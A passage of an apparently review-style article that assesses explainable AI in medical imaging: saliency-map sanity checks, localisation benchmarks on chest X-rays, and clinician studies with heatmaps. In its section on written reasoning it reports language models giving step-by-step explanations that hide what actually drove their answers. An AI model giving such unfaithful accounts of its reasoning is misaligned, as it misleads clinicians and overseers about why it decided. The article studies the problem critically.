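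Something similar can happen within a single model. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) used a language model to prepare training data. The language model took completed reasoning and, before each sentence about a region, inserted a box marking that region. A model trained on this data produces the box and then the sentence, as if it had inspected the region before describing it, although the descriptions in the training data were written before the boxes were added.

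The boxes vary in quality too. *RadSight* (2026) shows an X-ray where the correct box for a pneumothorax covers 2% of the image. One competing model's box included the right place but covered 32% of the image. RadSight's own box was nearly exact, but its developers chose the example, so it may not be typical.

### What each method offers and costs

Most of the evidence on how explanations affect clinicians concerns methods that assign importance to parts of the input, which for an image usually means a heatmap. A developer can add such a method to a finished model in an afternoon, which probably explains much of its popularity with researchers. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images, and 37 of them used methods of this type. The studies used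 explanation methods 101 times in total. Gradient-based heatmaps accounted for 45 of these uses, including 20 for Grad-CAM alone, while SHAP appeared nine times and LIME six. Counterfactuals appeared five times, and prototype networks and concept bottlenecks twice each. The list has no category for rationales written by language models. *Intelligent systems in healthcare* (Cálem, Moreira and Jorge, 2024), an earlier survey of 42 medical interfaces, also found that explanations based on input importance were the most common.

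| Method | What the clinician can learn | What it leaves out | What it takes to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Roughly which region raised the score | What the model detected there; fine detail | Access to the network's internals; no retraining |
| Integrated gradients | How much each pixel contributed relative to a baseline image | How pixels work together; dark signs, if the baseline is black | Access to the network; 20 to 300 passes per image |
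| Occlusion, LIME, SHAP | How the score changes when parts of the image disappear | What the model detected; reasons for a negative answer | No access to internals; many runs per image |
| Concept bottleneck | Which findings led to the diagnosis, and what happens if one is wrong | Anything not on the list of findings | Training images or reports with labelled findings; a new model |
| Prototype network | Which known example a region resembles | Why the two patches count as similar | A new model; some detailed marking by experts |
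| Case retrieval | What similar-looking patients turned out to have | How the diagnostic model reached its answer | A large archive with reliable diagnoses |
| Counterfactual image | What change in the image would change the answer | Whether other changes would do the same | A realistic image generator and checks on its edits |
| Written rationale | Reasons in clinical language, including context | Any guarantee that these reasons produced the answer | A vision–language model and example rationales |
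| Grounded report | Where each reported finding is supposed to be | Whether the model used that region | Sentences paired with boxes, many of them drawn by radiologists |

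## Do the explanations show what the model relied on?

Researchers judge heatmaps by different standards, and a map can meet one while failing another. A map is faithful if it reflects what determined the model's output, and it localises correctly if it marks the patient's disease. It is plausible if it looks right to a clinician, which it can do without being faithful or marking the disease.

A thought experiment in *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) shows how the three differ. In an imaginary collection of X-rays, every image with a fracture carries the letter R, and every image without one carries an L. These letters normally mark the patient's right and left sides. A network trained on this collection uses only the letters. Explanation method A highlights the letter, and explanation method B highlights bones at random.

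| | Faithful? | Marks the fracture? | Looks right to a radiologist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Method A (the letter)** | Yes | No | No |
| **Method B (random bones)** | No | Sometimes, by luck | Yes |

A researcher who counted how often each method hit the fracture would choose B. Only A would reveal that the network cannot detect fractures.

A faithful map can also look wrong when the model is working well. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe suppressor variables, which are unrelated to the disease but help a model remove noise from the signals that are related to it. A network might use the brightness of the shoulder to correct for an overexposed film. A faithful map would then colour the shoulder, and a radiologist would probably think that was a mistake.

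### Tests of faithfulness

An explanation's faithfulness cannot be checked directly, because nobody knows what a deep network relied on. Researchers therefore change the model and check whether the saliency map changes with it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks (the numbers learned in training) with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down until no learned weights remained. A map that depends on what the network has learned should look quite different by then.

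Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, but guided backpropagation failed, as did guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation works like a plain gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives crisp, attractive pictures. The pictures from both failed methods stayed practically the same however much of the network the researchers scrambled. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained model.

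Adebayo and colleagues also trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. As a medical example, they note that if explanations stayed the same when diagnoses were assigned to CT scans at random, those explanations could not have been about the link between scan and diagnosis.

After the researchers scrambled several blocks of a network, a viewer could still make out the bird from the original photograph in the integrated gradients map, even though the map's pattern of positive and negative values no longer correlated with that of the original map. Integrated gradients multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the image shows through whatever the gradients are. With a chest X-ray, the same effect could produce a map with recognisable ribs and lung edges from a network that has learned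 nothing.

Passing the test shows only that the map depends on the model in some way. Failing it is not conclusive either, because the result can depend on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects and trained each model to name one of them. Guided backpropagation, which had failed earlier, passed on these images and highlighted the object that determined the label. A photograph of a single object probably contains little else for a map to highlight, whatever the model has learned.

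A more direct test reveals only the parts of the image that the map ranks highest and measures how much of the model's original answer comes back. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* reports this for chest X-rays. The best method, a variant of integrated gradients, scored 0.735. Revealing parts at random scored 0.683, and Grad-CAM scored 0.594, although its maps looked more focused. These scores call for caution because a half-hidden X-ray is unlike anything in the training data, a problem that also affects explanations made by masking. The paper advises caution for a weaker reason, that the measure disagreed with visual inspection, but the test is meant to check what the model relied on regardless of how the map looks.

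### Do the maps mark the disease?

Arun, Gaw and colleagues, including Adebayo, ran these tests on eight saliency methods in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020). They used networks that detected pneumothorax or pneumonia on chest X-rays, and every method failed at least one test.

The localisation score measures how well each map picked out the pixels that radiologists had marked, where 1 is perfect. The baseline was an "average mask", made by averaging the marked regions from earlier patients, so it contains no information about the patient at hand. For pneumothorax, the average mask scored 0.142, and Grad-CAM's score was not statistically different. Grad-CAM therefore located a pneumothorax about as well as a guess based on where one usually appears. The best method, XRAI, which builds its map from whole regions instead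 of single pixels, scored 0.224. A network trained specifically to outline pneumothorax scored 0.404.

XRAI, the method that marked disease best, failed the randomisation test on both diseases, so it was among the least sensitive to what the model had learned. Grad-CAM passed on both. Guided backpropagation also passed, although it had failed in the 2018 study, which used different images and a different criterion. Arun and colleagues counted a pass when scrambling the model made a map less similar to the original than the maps of two random patients are to each other. Eye specialists rated guided backpropagation highly in another study that Arun and colleagues cite, but this offers little reassurance given the method's mixed results on the randomisation test.

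The researchers also trained the same kind of network twice and compared the maps. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, XRAI maps for pneumothorax scored 0.643, and maps from SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the image, scored 0.176. Outlines from two networks trained specifically for outlining scored 0.976. Two equally accurate networks may rely on different features, so a map with low repeatability may still be faithful. Low repeatability is still unsettling for a clinician, because the red area could move after a software update while the diagnosis stayed the same.

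*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared heatmaps with radiologists' own performance. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays as the reference, and three others marked the same images to show how closely humans agree. Grad-CAM was generally the best of seven heatmap methods, but its overlap with the reference was on average 26.6% worse than the second group's, and its hottest point fell inside the outline 29.4% less often.

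Results varied widely around the average. Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2% worse than the radiologists' for lung lesions, which tend to be small, but 56.1% better for consolidation. The network detected support devices, such as tubes and wires, almost perfectly (AUROC 0.969), yet the map's hottest point landed on them only 36% of the time. The network may have recognised patients with devices by some other sign, or Grad-CAM may have put the colour in the wrong place. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether poor localisation comes from the model or the map, and no comparison with radiologists' outlines could settle it.

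Radiologists' outlines are an imperfect target. Wienholt and colleagues point out that radiologists mark an enlarged heart by outlining the whole organ, while a network may need only its edges. The scores also need a baseline. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) moves the box a radiologist drew to another part of the image and scores it again. A heatmap that scores no higher than this displaced box gives no evidence that it located the finding.

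### Newer models

Tests published in 2026 gave broadly similar results to earlier ones. The table shows hit rates, the share of findings for which a map's hottest point falls inside the reference outline. The two studies average over findings differently, so figures can be compared only within each study.

| Study | Model and map | Map's hit rate | Radiologists' hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wienholt and colleagues | Convolutional network, Grad-CAM | 0.376 | 0.814 |
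| Wienholt and colleagues | MedicalPatchNet, its own map | 0.485 | 0.814 |
| Chapagai and colleagues | Convolutional network, Grad-CAM | 0.575 | 0.888 |
| Chapagai and colleagues | Vision transformer, Grad-CAM | 0.381 | 0.888 |

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on X-rays from one US hospital. One was a vision transformer, a newer design that splits an image into patches and relates each patch to all the others. Grad-CAM worked poorly on it, often spreading colour almost evenly over the image.

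Their main experiment tested whether a map can warn that an answer is wrong, which is closer to what a clinician wants to know. They ran both models on more than 25,000 X-rays from the original hospital, a second US hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models flagged were false alarms. For each flag, they calculated how strongly the map was concentrated on the chest. If the chest covers half the image and contains 80% of the colour, the concentration is 0.80 / 0.50 = 1.6. An even spread gives 1.

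Suppose a reader is given one correct and one false flag from the convolutional network at the original hospital. Choosing the flag with the more concentrated map would find the correct one 48% of the time, which is about chance. Choosing the flag with the higher confidence (how far the score lay above the threshold) would find it 65% of the time. In Hanoi, the figures were 62% for the map and about 68% for confidence. Adding the map to an error detector based on confidence improved detection by a negligible amount at best. In Hanoi, it made the convolutional network's detector worse, because the detector had learned from the original hospital's data that a concentrated map was a slight sign of error, when in Hanoi it was a sign of correctness.

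These maps had easily passed the randomisation test, so they depended on what the models had learned, but they were still useless for catching mistakes. Concentration on the chest is a crude measure, though, and a radiologist who sees exactly where the colour lies has more information.

A convolutional network typically computes its score by averaging each of its last feature maps over the image and adding the averages with weights. The class activation map contains the same terms before averaging, laid out on a grid. As Chapagai and colleagues put it, the map is an exact rearrangement of the score, so it is not independent evidence about the decision. If the network misclassifies a skin fold as consolidation, the map will colour the skin fold, which helps only a reader who recognises it as one.

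Even then, the colour shows location only approximately, because each cell of the last layer draws on a wide area of the image. Wienholt and colleagues designed MedicalPatchNet to avoid this. It cuts the X-ray into 64 squares, scores each one separately, and averages the scores. Nothing outside a square can affect its score, so the design guarantees that the map is faithful to the model, at least about location. Across the ten findings with outlines, the model's AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for an ordinary network built from the same parts, although it did worse on pneumonia.

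The model's hit rate was 0.485. With an ordinary heatmap, a miss may only mean that the map is inaccurate. This model's map shows where the evidence came from, so in many of the misses the network's strongest evidence must have been outside the radiologists' outline. Some of that evidence is legitimate, such as the edge of a heart, but some is not. In one false diagnosis of pneumothorax, the map traced a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. The model's design also prevents it from combining signs from distant parts of the image, and its map does not show what it detected inside a square.

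### Can a radiologist predict the AI?

An explanation that shows how a system works should let a person predict its answers, including its wrong ones. *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021) tested this with an AI that detects pneumothorax. It used a method called Bayesian Teaching, which chooses examples the way a good teacher might. For each new X-ray, the software drew 10,000 sets of four earlier cases, each with one correct detection, one correct all-clear, one false alarm and one miss. It fitted a copy of the AI's decision rule to each set alone, then picked a set whose copy gave the same answer as the AI on the new X-ray.

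Seven radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty) and one medical student took part. They diagnosed the new X-ray themselves, studied the four examples with their heatmaps, looked at the heatmap for the new image, and predicted the AI's answer. On average, they predicted correctly on 6 of 8 trials, with a range of 5 to 7. The AI was wrong on half of the trials, so guessing would give 4 correct predictions on average. Participants who assumed that the AI always agreed with them would also average 4, if their own diagnoses were equally accurate on the trials the AI got right and the trials it got wrong.

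The study was small, with eight people and 64 predictions, and nobody made predictions without the explanations, so we can't tell how much the explanations helped. The result is also less surprising given the type of heatmap, which showed the AI's pixel-by-pixel estimate of where air had leaked. The AI based its answer on how many pixels had high estimates, so a participant who saw a bright patch could more or less read off the answer. A Grad-CAM map would not allow this so easily.

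The participants also decided whether they would certify the AI for similar images, this time knowing its answer. They certified it in 46 of 64 cases where it was right and in 25 of 64 where it was wrong. Adding the four examples to the heatmap made no reliable difference. In 16 of the 25 cases where they certified the AI although it was wrong, they said they did so because they agreed with its diagnosis. They mostly seem to have approved the AI when it matched their own reading, which they could have done without any explanation.

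### Written reasoning

The steps in a chain-of-thought explanation may not be what determined the model's answer. Even an accidental hint in the prompt can determine the answer while the explanation gives other reasons.

Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models can give explanations that leave out what influenced their answers. They gave the models prompts containing worked examples in which the correct option was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote step-by-step justifications that did not mention the pattern. A referral note that reads "pneumonia?" could influence a radiology model in the same way. The model might answer "pneumonia" because of the note and then describe a consolidation as the reason.

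*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, the 2026 paper mentioned earlier, suggests that the problem is more serious. If a model gives the same answer without the X-ray, the answer in that run cannot have depended on the patchy white area the model describes. The model may still have used the X-ray when it had one, since it could reach the same answer in different ways. To find out, a researcher would have to alter the image, for example by erasing the white area, and check whether both the description and the diagnosis change.

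A rationale can be unfaithful to what the model relied on and still be correct about the patient, for example by directing a radiologist to a real consolidation. It can also be wrong when the answer is right. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study of news fact-checking in which 25% of the explanations written by GPT-4, a language model, gave incorrect reasons for correct verdicts. A radiologist can check whether the described finding is on the scan, but she can't tell from the text whether that finding influenced the answer.

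### Trust in a single decision

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that current explanations cannot justify trust in a single decision. A clinician looking at a heatmap has to guess what the model responded to, and people tend to assume that it relied on the feature they would have used themselves. Explanation methods also make errors of their own, and the clinician cannot tell whether the map in front of her is wrong. Even a perfect map may not help. Afroogh and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who is deciding whether to biopsy a breast lesion and gains nothing from a map that highlights the lesion she has already found.

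Ghassemi and her co-authors want to rely instead on validation, meaning thorough testing of the system on patients, including patients from other hospitals. Medicine already treats drugs this way. Doctors prescribed acetaminophen (paracetamol) for decades because there was good evidence that it worked, even though they didn't fully understand how.

Validation shows only how well a system performs on average. A radiologist may know that a system is right for 90% of patients and still want to know whether this patient is among the other 10%, and explanations were supposed to help with that. The results of Chapagai and colleagues support Ghassemi's side on this point, at least for heatmaps. The model's own confidence was a better guide to individual errors than the heatmap, though still not a very good one.

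*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper by about fifty researchers including Ghassemi, goes further. It argues that when an explanation is added to an existing deep network, a full account of what the network computes would be too complicated for a clinician to use, and any account simple enough to use must leave out or misstate what the network does. The paper exempts models that are interpretable by design from this criticism. It proposes instead that qualified experts verify and certify a system's outputs, while the study of model internals continues as technical research.

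The dilemma seems overstated. "Covering this patch lowers the score by 0.40" is both simple and true of the model. It is incomplete, but whether that matters depends on the question someone wants to answer with it. Certification by experts also leaves the radiologist with the same average as before.

Defenders of explanations reply that they help developers find faults before a system reaches patients. The standard example is *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), by Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee. They used heatmaps and artificially altered X-rays to examine networks that appeared to detect COVID-19 accurately. Wienholt and colleagues recount that some of these networks relied on side markers and on brightness at the edges of the image. Such features can indicate where an X-ray was taken, and a network can use that to predict the diagnosis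 if the infected and healthy patients in its training data came from different hospitals.

DeGrave and his co-authors also argue that validation is not enough. A shortcut may work at the next hospital too, so a model can pass an external test without detecting disease. They conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use. This is a good argument for having developers inspect a model, but a much weaker one for showing clinicians a map with every patient. A developer can look through hundreds of maps, so errors in individual maps matter little. If the colour keeps falling on the letter in the corner, she can paint out the letter and see whether the diagnoses change. A clinician has only the map for the patient being treated, and usually can't run that experiment.

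Maps can fail to reveal shortcuts, even to developers. Wienholt and colleagues note that a bias affecting the whole image, such as the contrast typical of one manufacturer's scanners, influences every patch alike. The resulting map is fairly even and does not show the cause.

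## Do visual explanations make clinicians more accurate than AI advice alone?

To decide whether to show heatmaps alongside an AI system's answers, a hospital needs to know whether radiologists diagnose more accurately with both than with the answers alone. Few experiments with clinicians test this, and their results conflict. A randomised trial on chest X-rays found that heatmaps improved accuracy, a study on brain tumours found almost no improvement, and a study on breast images found lower accuracy with heatmaps.

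### Chest X-rays

The best evidence for heatmaps is a randomised trial by Senoner and colleagues, in which 113 radiologists checked images for lung lesions in an online task in February and March 2024. Balanced accuracy was 79.1% with the AI score alone and 83.8% with the heatmap as well. The 95% confidence interval for the difference (roughly, the range of true differences compatible with the data) is 1.1 to 8.3 percentage points, so the benefit could be small or large. Radiologists in both groups spent a little over 10 seconds on a typical image, so the heatmap did not slow them down.

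The gain came entirely from X-rays without a lesion. Sensitivity, which the paper calls the "disease detection rate", was 90.4% in both groups. The paper also calls X-rays with a lesion "negatives", the reverse of medical usage. Given the balanced accuracies, specificity must have been about 67.8% without the heatmap and 77.2% with it. On the 43 X-rays without a lesion, the average radiologist therefore raised about 14 false alarms without the heatmap and 10 with it. In a clinic, that would mean fewer unnecessary CT scans but no additional cancers found.

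The AI detected five of the seven lesions and cleared 40 of the 43 healthy X-rays, so it was right on 45 of the 50 images. That makes p, the AI's accuracy in the reliance formula, 0.90. Putting in the rates at which the radiologists followed right advice and overrode wrong advice gives their plain accuracy, the share of all 50 images they got right:

without the heatmap: 0.90 × 0.724 + 0.10 × 0.577 = 0.709

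with the heatmap: 0.90 × 0.821 + 0.10 × 0.508 = 0.790

The sensitivity and specificity above give the same two results, so the published figures are consistent. The gain is 8 points in plain accuracy but only 4.7 points in balanced accuracy, because healthy X-rays made up 86% of the set but count for only half of balanced accuracy.

The next table applies the same rates to less accurate AI systems, although in practice the rates would probably shift.

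| AI accuracy (p) | Plain accuracy without heatmap | Plain accuracy with heatmap | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (as in the trial) | 70.9% | 79.0% | 8.0 points |
| 0.70 | 68.0% | 72.7% | 4.7 points |
| 0.50 | 65.1% | 66.5% | 1.4 points |

The heatmap made radiologists only slightly better at telling right advice from wrong. Without it, they followed 72.4% of right advice and 42.3% of wrong advice, a gap of 30.1 points. With it, they followed 82.1% and 49.2%, a gap of 32.9 points. Plain accuracy rose by 8 points, mostly because radiologists agreed more often overall with an AI that was usually right. If the heatmap had made them 6.9 points more likely to follow any advice, right or wrong, plain accuracy would still have risen by 5.5 points.

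Radiologists overrode wrong advice less often with the heatmap (50.8% of the time, compared with 57.7% without it), contrary to what Senoner and colleagues had expected. But the AI made only five errors, so the difference is about a third of an image per radiologist, and the paper reports no significance test for it. The drop probably came mostly from the three healthy X-rays that the AI flagged, since the radiologists' detection of lesions didn't change. The heatmap may well make a false alarm more convincing by putting a coloured spot on a healthy lung.

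The score may also have been hard to interpret without a heatmap. It ran from 0 (certainly a lesion) to 100 (certainly no lesion), and the researchers told radiologists that any score below 90 indicated a suspected lesion. A score of 85 was therefore a warning, even though it looks reassuring. The heatmap may have helped partly by making such warnings clearer, in which case the words "lesion suspected" could have provided some of the same benefit.

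### Brain tumours

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, tested a heatmap on gliomas, a group of brain tumours. The task was to tell from an MRI scan whether a tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive type (grade IV), or a grade II or III glioma. The answer helps surgeons decide whether to remove as much of the tumour as possible, take a biopsy or wait.

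Thirty-five Canadian neurosurgeons, 21 of them still in training, took part between October 2021 and February 2022, and 29 finished. Each read up to 25 scans, first grading the tumour without help. They then saw the AI's answer and could change the grade, and finally saw a colour map and could change it again. The AI was right on 22 of the 25 scans. To make the map, the researchers compared 16 explanation methods and chose SmoothGrad, which best reflected the model's decision process in their tests, so a careless choice of method is unlikely to explain the result.

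Average accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's answer, and 88.5% with both the answer and the map. The gain from the AI's answer was statistically significant (p = 0.002), but the further gain from the map was not (p = 0.35). Here p is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the true difference were zero, and is unrelated to the p in the reliance formula.

A non-significant result can mean that an effect is small or that the study was too small to detect it. Working backwards from the p-value gives a rough range for the effect here. If the researchers used an ordinary two-sided test, the map's true average effect was probably between a loss of about 1 point and a gain of about 2.5. A modest benefit is therefore possible, but a gain of 5 points or more would be surprising.

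The map seldom changed neurosurgeons' answers. A gain of 0.8 points is a fifth of one scan per neurosurgeon, out of 25. Ud Din and colleagues, whose review covers this study, report that 31% of the changes neurosurgeons made after seeing the map were wrong. Together, these figures imply roughly one changed answer for every two neurosurgeons across the 25 scans.

The map might have had more influence if it had appeared together with the AI's answer, because neurosurgeons who had already given a grade twice could have been reluctant to change it. The AI's answer may also have looked more useful than it was, because the neurosurgeons saw it on their second look at the scan, and a second look can help by itself.

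Jin and colleagues blame the content of the maps. The maps coloured regions without giving reasons or describing clinical features, so they did not help doctors recognise a wrong answer. The neurosurgeons also rated, from 0 to 10, how well each map agreed with their own judgement. In the paper's four illustrated examples, the maps for two right answers scored 7.3 and 3.1, and the maps for two wrong answers scored 4.1 and 6.7. The researchers picked these examples to show all four combinations of right or wrong answers and high or low ratings, and they question the reference diagnosis for the one that scored 6.7. The examples still show that a neurosurgeon can find a map unconvincing when the AI is right.

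### Breast lesions

*The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) found that clinicians became less accurate as they received more explanation. The 28 clinicians, mostly in the United States, included 17 radiologists and five oncologists. They classified breast images as healthy, benign tumour or malignant tumour, with help from an AI that was 81% accurate.

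All participants went through five conditions in the same order, with ten images in each. They worked alone in the first. In the second they saw the AI's answer, and in the third they also saw a probability for each diagnosis. The fourth added the tumour's estimated location, and the fifth used a location map that distinguished high-confidence from low-confidence areas.

| Condition | Estimated accuracy |
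|---|---|
| AI's answer alone | 73.6% |
| With probabilities | 74.1% |
| With probabilities and tumour location | 66.3% |
| With probabilities, location and confidence in the location | 66.8% |

Clinicians did better in all four AI conditions than on their own. They did significantly worse in the two conditions that included a location than with the AI's answer alone. The most detailed version also took them longer, and they found it harder to understand.

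The fixed order is a serious weakness. Participants saw the location maps only after 30 other images, so they may have been tired or bored. The batches may also have differed in difficulty. With ten images per condition, each image is worth 10 points, so a single extra AI error in a batch could account for much of the drop. Randomising the order, or giving different clinicians different conditions, would have dealt with these problems. The paper is also unclear about what the clinicians were looking at, since it describes the AI's training images as ultrasound and the test images as mammograms.

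If the drop is real, overreliance is an unlikely cause. Compared with when they saw the AI's answer alone, clinicians agreed with the AI about as much in the second-to-last condition and slightly less in the final one. Agreeing less with an AI that is right four times out of five would normally lower accuracy. Perhaps a badly placed outline led some clinicians to reject a correct diagnosis. Ud Din and colleagues cite the study as evidence of automation bias, but that does not fit well with the fall in agreement.

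An earlier breast study instead showed radiologists a heatmap before the AI's answer. For *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (2022), Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues had four radiologists at a Munich hospital classify 200 lesions as benign or malignant from cropped mammograms in 2020. All the lesions were in category 4 of BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast images, meaning they were suspicious enough to need a biopsy. Biopsies had established the correct answers. The AI was right about 73% of the time.

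The researchers made the heatmap by occlusion, hiding parts of the image in turn. Unaided, the radiologists diagnosed 75.0% of the lesions correctly. Their accuracy did not change significantly when they saw the heatmap without the AI's answer (75.3%), but it rose significantly, to 77.8%, when they saw the heatmap with the AI's answer and certainty. When they changed a diagnosis because of the heatmap alone, the new diagnosis was wrong 55% of the time, compared with 37% for the other changes.

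The paper reports a sensitivity of 76.3% and a specificity of 76.7% for the heatmap condition. Overall accuracy must lie between the two, but the reported accuracy does not, so one of the three figures must be wrong. If the sensitivity and specificity are right, accuracy would be about 76.5%, and the gain from the heatmap would be 1.5 points rather than 0.3. With only four readers, neither gain would be convincing.

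Jungmann and colleagues did not test the AI's answer without the heatmap, so we can't tell how much, if any, of the final 2.8-point gain came from the heatmap rather than the advice. Three of the four radiologists considered the heatmap useful for checking the quality of the AI, even though it had not measurably improved their diagnoses. They also found it unintuitive at first, because it mostly coloured the border between the lesion and the surrounding tissue, while they were looking for signs such as asymmetry or distortion. All four became more comfortable with it during the study.

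### Lung nodules on CT

Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024) tested a different kind of visual aid in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*. Twenty radiologists from seven Dutch medical centres each assessed seven CT scans for lung nodules, first alone and then with AI advice. The AI marked the nodules it detected, classified each as benign or malignant, and gave its confidence. Half of the radiologists also saw a column that explained each classification by listing the nodule's diameter, solidity, margin and location.

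After seeing the advice, radiologists changed the number of reported nodules in 27 of the 140 assessments, the estimated probability of cancer in 32 and the recommended follow-up in 12. The explanation made no significant difference to how often they changed any of these. The recommended follow-up matched the guidelines in 94 assessments before the AI advice and 100 after it. But only 12 follow-up recommendations changed across both groups, so the study was very unlikely to show whether the explanation led to better ones.

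The study did find that trust fell significantly among the radiologists who saw explanations, but not among the others. Some who saw explanations wondered why nodules with similar listed features got different probabilities of cancer. Two expert radiologists had written the lists by hand, but the participants believed the AI had produced them. The AI may never have used those features, so its probabilities would not necessarily follow them. The mismatch they noticed came from unfaithful explanations, but they probably took it for a fault in the AI's predictions.

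A drop in trust could be useful if it led radiologists to check the AI more carefully. Ewals and colleagues suggest that the drop may have been appropriate because the model was inconsistent. But the radiologists' willingness to change their assessments did not fall measurably.

### Why the results differ

The results of the chest X-ray trial and the brain tumour study may conflict partly because the studies differed in how much accuracy clinicians could still gain by agreeing with the AI. The table compares the AI's accuracy with that of clinicians who saw its advice. The figures for Senoner and colleagues are the plain accuracies calculated above, since the brain tumour study did not use balanced accuracy.

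| Study | AI by itself | Clinicians with advice alone | Clinicians with advice and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senoner and colleagues (chest X-rays) | 90% | 71% | 79% |
| Jin and colleagues (brain MRI) | 88% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

With advice alone, the radiologists were 19 points less accurate than the AI, so anything that made them agree with it more often would have raised their plain accuracy. The neurosurgeons were already as accurate as the AI before they saw a map. To do better, they would have had to overrule it on the three scans it got wrong while accepting its other answers, and the maps did not help them do that.

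The neurosurgeons may have agreed with the AI more readily because they saw its test results before they started. Senoner and colleagues told their radiologists only that the AI could make mistakes. If this explains the difference, telling clinicians how accurate the AI is might produce some of the heatmap's benefit. A trial could test this by adding a group that gets the score and the accuracy figure but no heatmap.

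The tasks also differed. A map of where the model responded is of little use to a neurosurgeon who can already see the tumour and wants to know its grade, or to a radiologist reading a mammogram cropped around a single lesion. But a radiologist reading a chest X-ray may be unsure whether a faint spot is a lesion. If the map leaves that spot uncoloured, she has a reason to dismiss it, which would fit the fall in false alarms.

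However, showing clinicians where to look doesn't always help in a search task. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study by Gulum and colleagues in which heatmaps did not improve ten radiologists' detection of prostate lesions on MRI. In a companion study, radiologists complained that such maps marked the wrong places. Tests on chest X-rays have also shown that many heatmaps are not accurate enough to use.

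The review covers two other relevant experiments. Natali and colleagues added coloured saliency maps to AI predictions for 16 orthopaedists and found no improvement in accuracy. Famiglini and colleagues tested several versions of a class activation map on 16 clinicians and found that maps from earlier layers of the network, in conventional colours, led to higher accuracy than maps from later layers. Maps from earlier layers usually show finer detail, so a poor result with one heatmap may not apply to a better-designed one.

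### Counting the positive studies

Simply counting results gives a much more favourable picture. Ud Din and colleagues searched five databases up to November 2025, and 34 of the 51 studies in their review explicitly measured the effect on decisions. Of these, 23 (about two-thirds) reported a benefit, six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found harm.

The reviewers warn against relying on this. The median study had ten clinicians. The reviewers rated 31 studies as having a high risk of bias, 13 as moderate and eight as low. These counts add up to 52, so the reviewers seem to have counted one study twice. The ratings partly reflect study size, because the reviewers automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk.

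The count also combines two comparisons, because the reviewers accepted either "no explanation" or "no AI" as the baseline. Good advice can make a comparison with "no AI" positive even when the explanation is useless. The reviewers list the neurosurgeon study among the positive results because accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, but 5.2 of those 6 points came from the AI's answer. Elsewhere in the review, they correctly say that the map added nothing significant. They also describe Jungmann and colleagues' result as an improvement, although that study cannot separate the effect of the heatmap from that of the answer.

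Small studies add a second distortion. Suppose ten clinicians read the same cases with and without an explanation, and the explanation truly raises accuracy by 1 point on average. Suppose also that the change varies between clinicians with a standard deviation of 5 points, roughly what the neurosurgeon study implies. The observed average change would have to reach about 3.6 points to be statistically significant. Most such studies would find no significant effect, and any that found a significant benefit would overstate it at least threefold. If researchers are more likely to publish positive findings, the effect will look larger and more reliable in published studies than it is.

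A simple count of studies gives one with four radiologists the same weight as one with a hundred. This count also leaves out the trial by Senoner and colleagues, which was larger than nearly all of the studies in the review and had results that favoured heatmaps.

The eight studies with a low risk of bias support explanations less than the full count does. As the review describes them, none shows clinicians diagnosing more accurately with an explanation than with AI advice alone. They include the neurosurgeon study and the study by Rezaeian and colleagues, which was rated low risk even though its conditions came in a fixed order. In a third study, run in a working emergency department, doctors did not change their diagnoses. Most of the others measured how well people understood or liked the explanations.

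Ud Din and colleagues conclude that explanations based on examples, such as similar cases and counterfactual images, look more promising than heatmaps. The largest study behind this conclusion, by Mertes and colleagues, randomly assigned 118 people to see counterfactual images or one of two kinds of heatmap. Those who saw counterfactuals reported more trust and satisfaction, and understood the AI better. But the participants were not medical experts, and no group saw the AI's answer without an explanation. The study gives a reason to try counterfactuals with radiologists, but it doesn't show that they would improve diagnoses.

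The count also gives little information about cases where the AI is wrong, so it can miss errors that clinicians make because they follow the AI more often. Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations make clinicians more or less likely to accept wrong advice. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect.

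## What do explanations do when the AI is wrong?

Clinicians often follow wrong AI advice even when it comes without an explanation. An explanation could make this worse by making the advice more credible, or better by exposing the mistake. Finding out which requires a comparison with how clinicians respond to wrong advice that has no explanation.

### Wrong advice by itself

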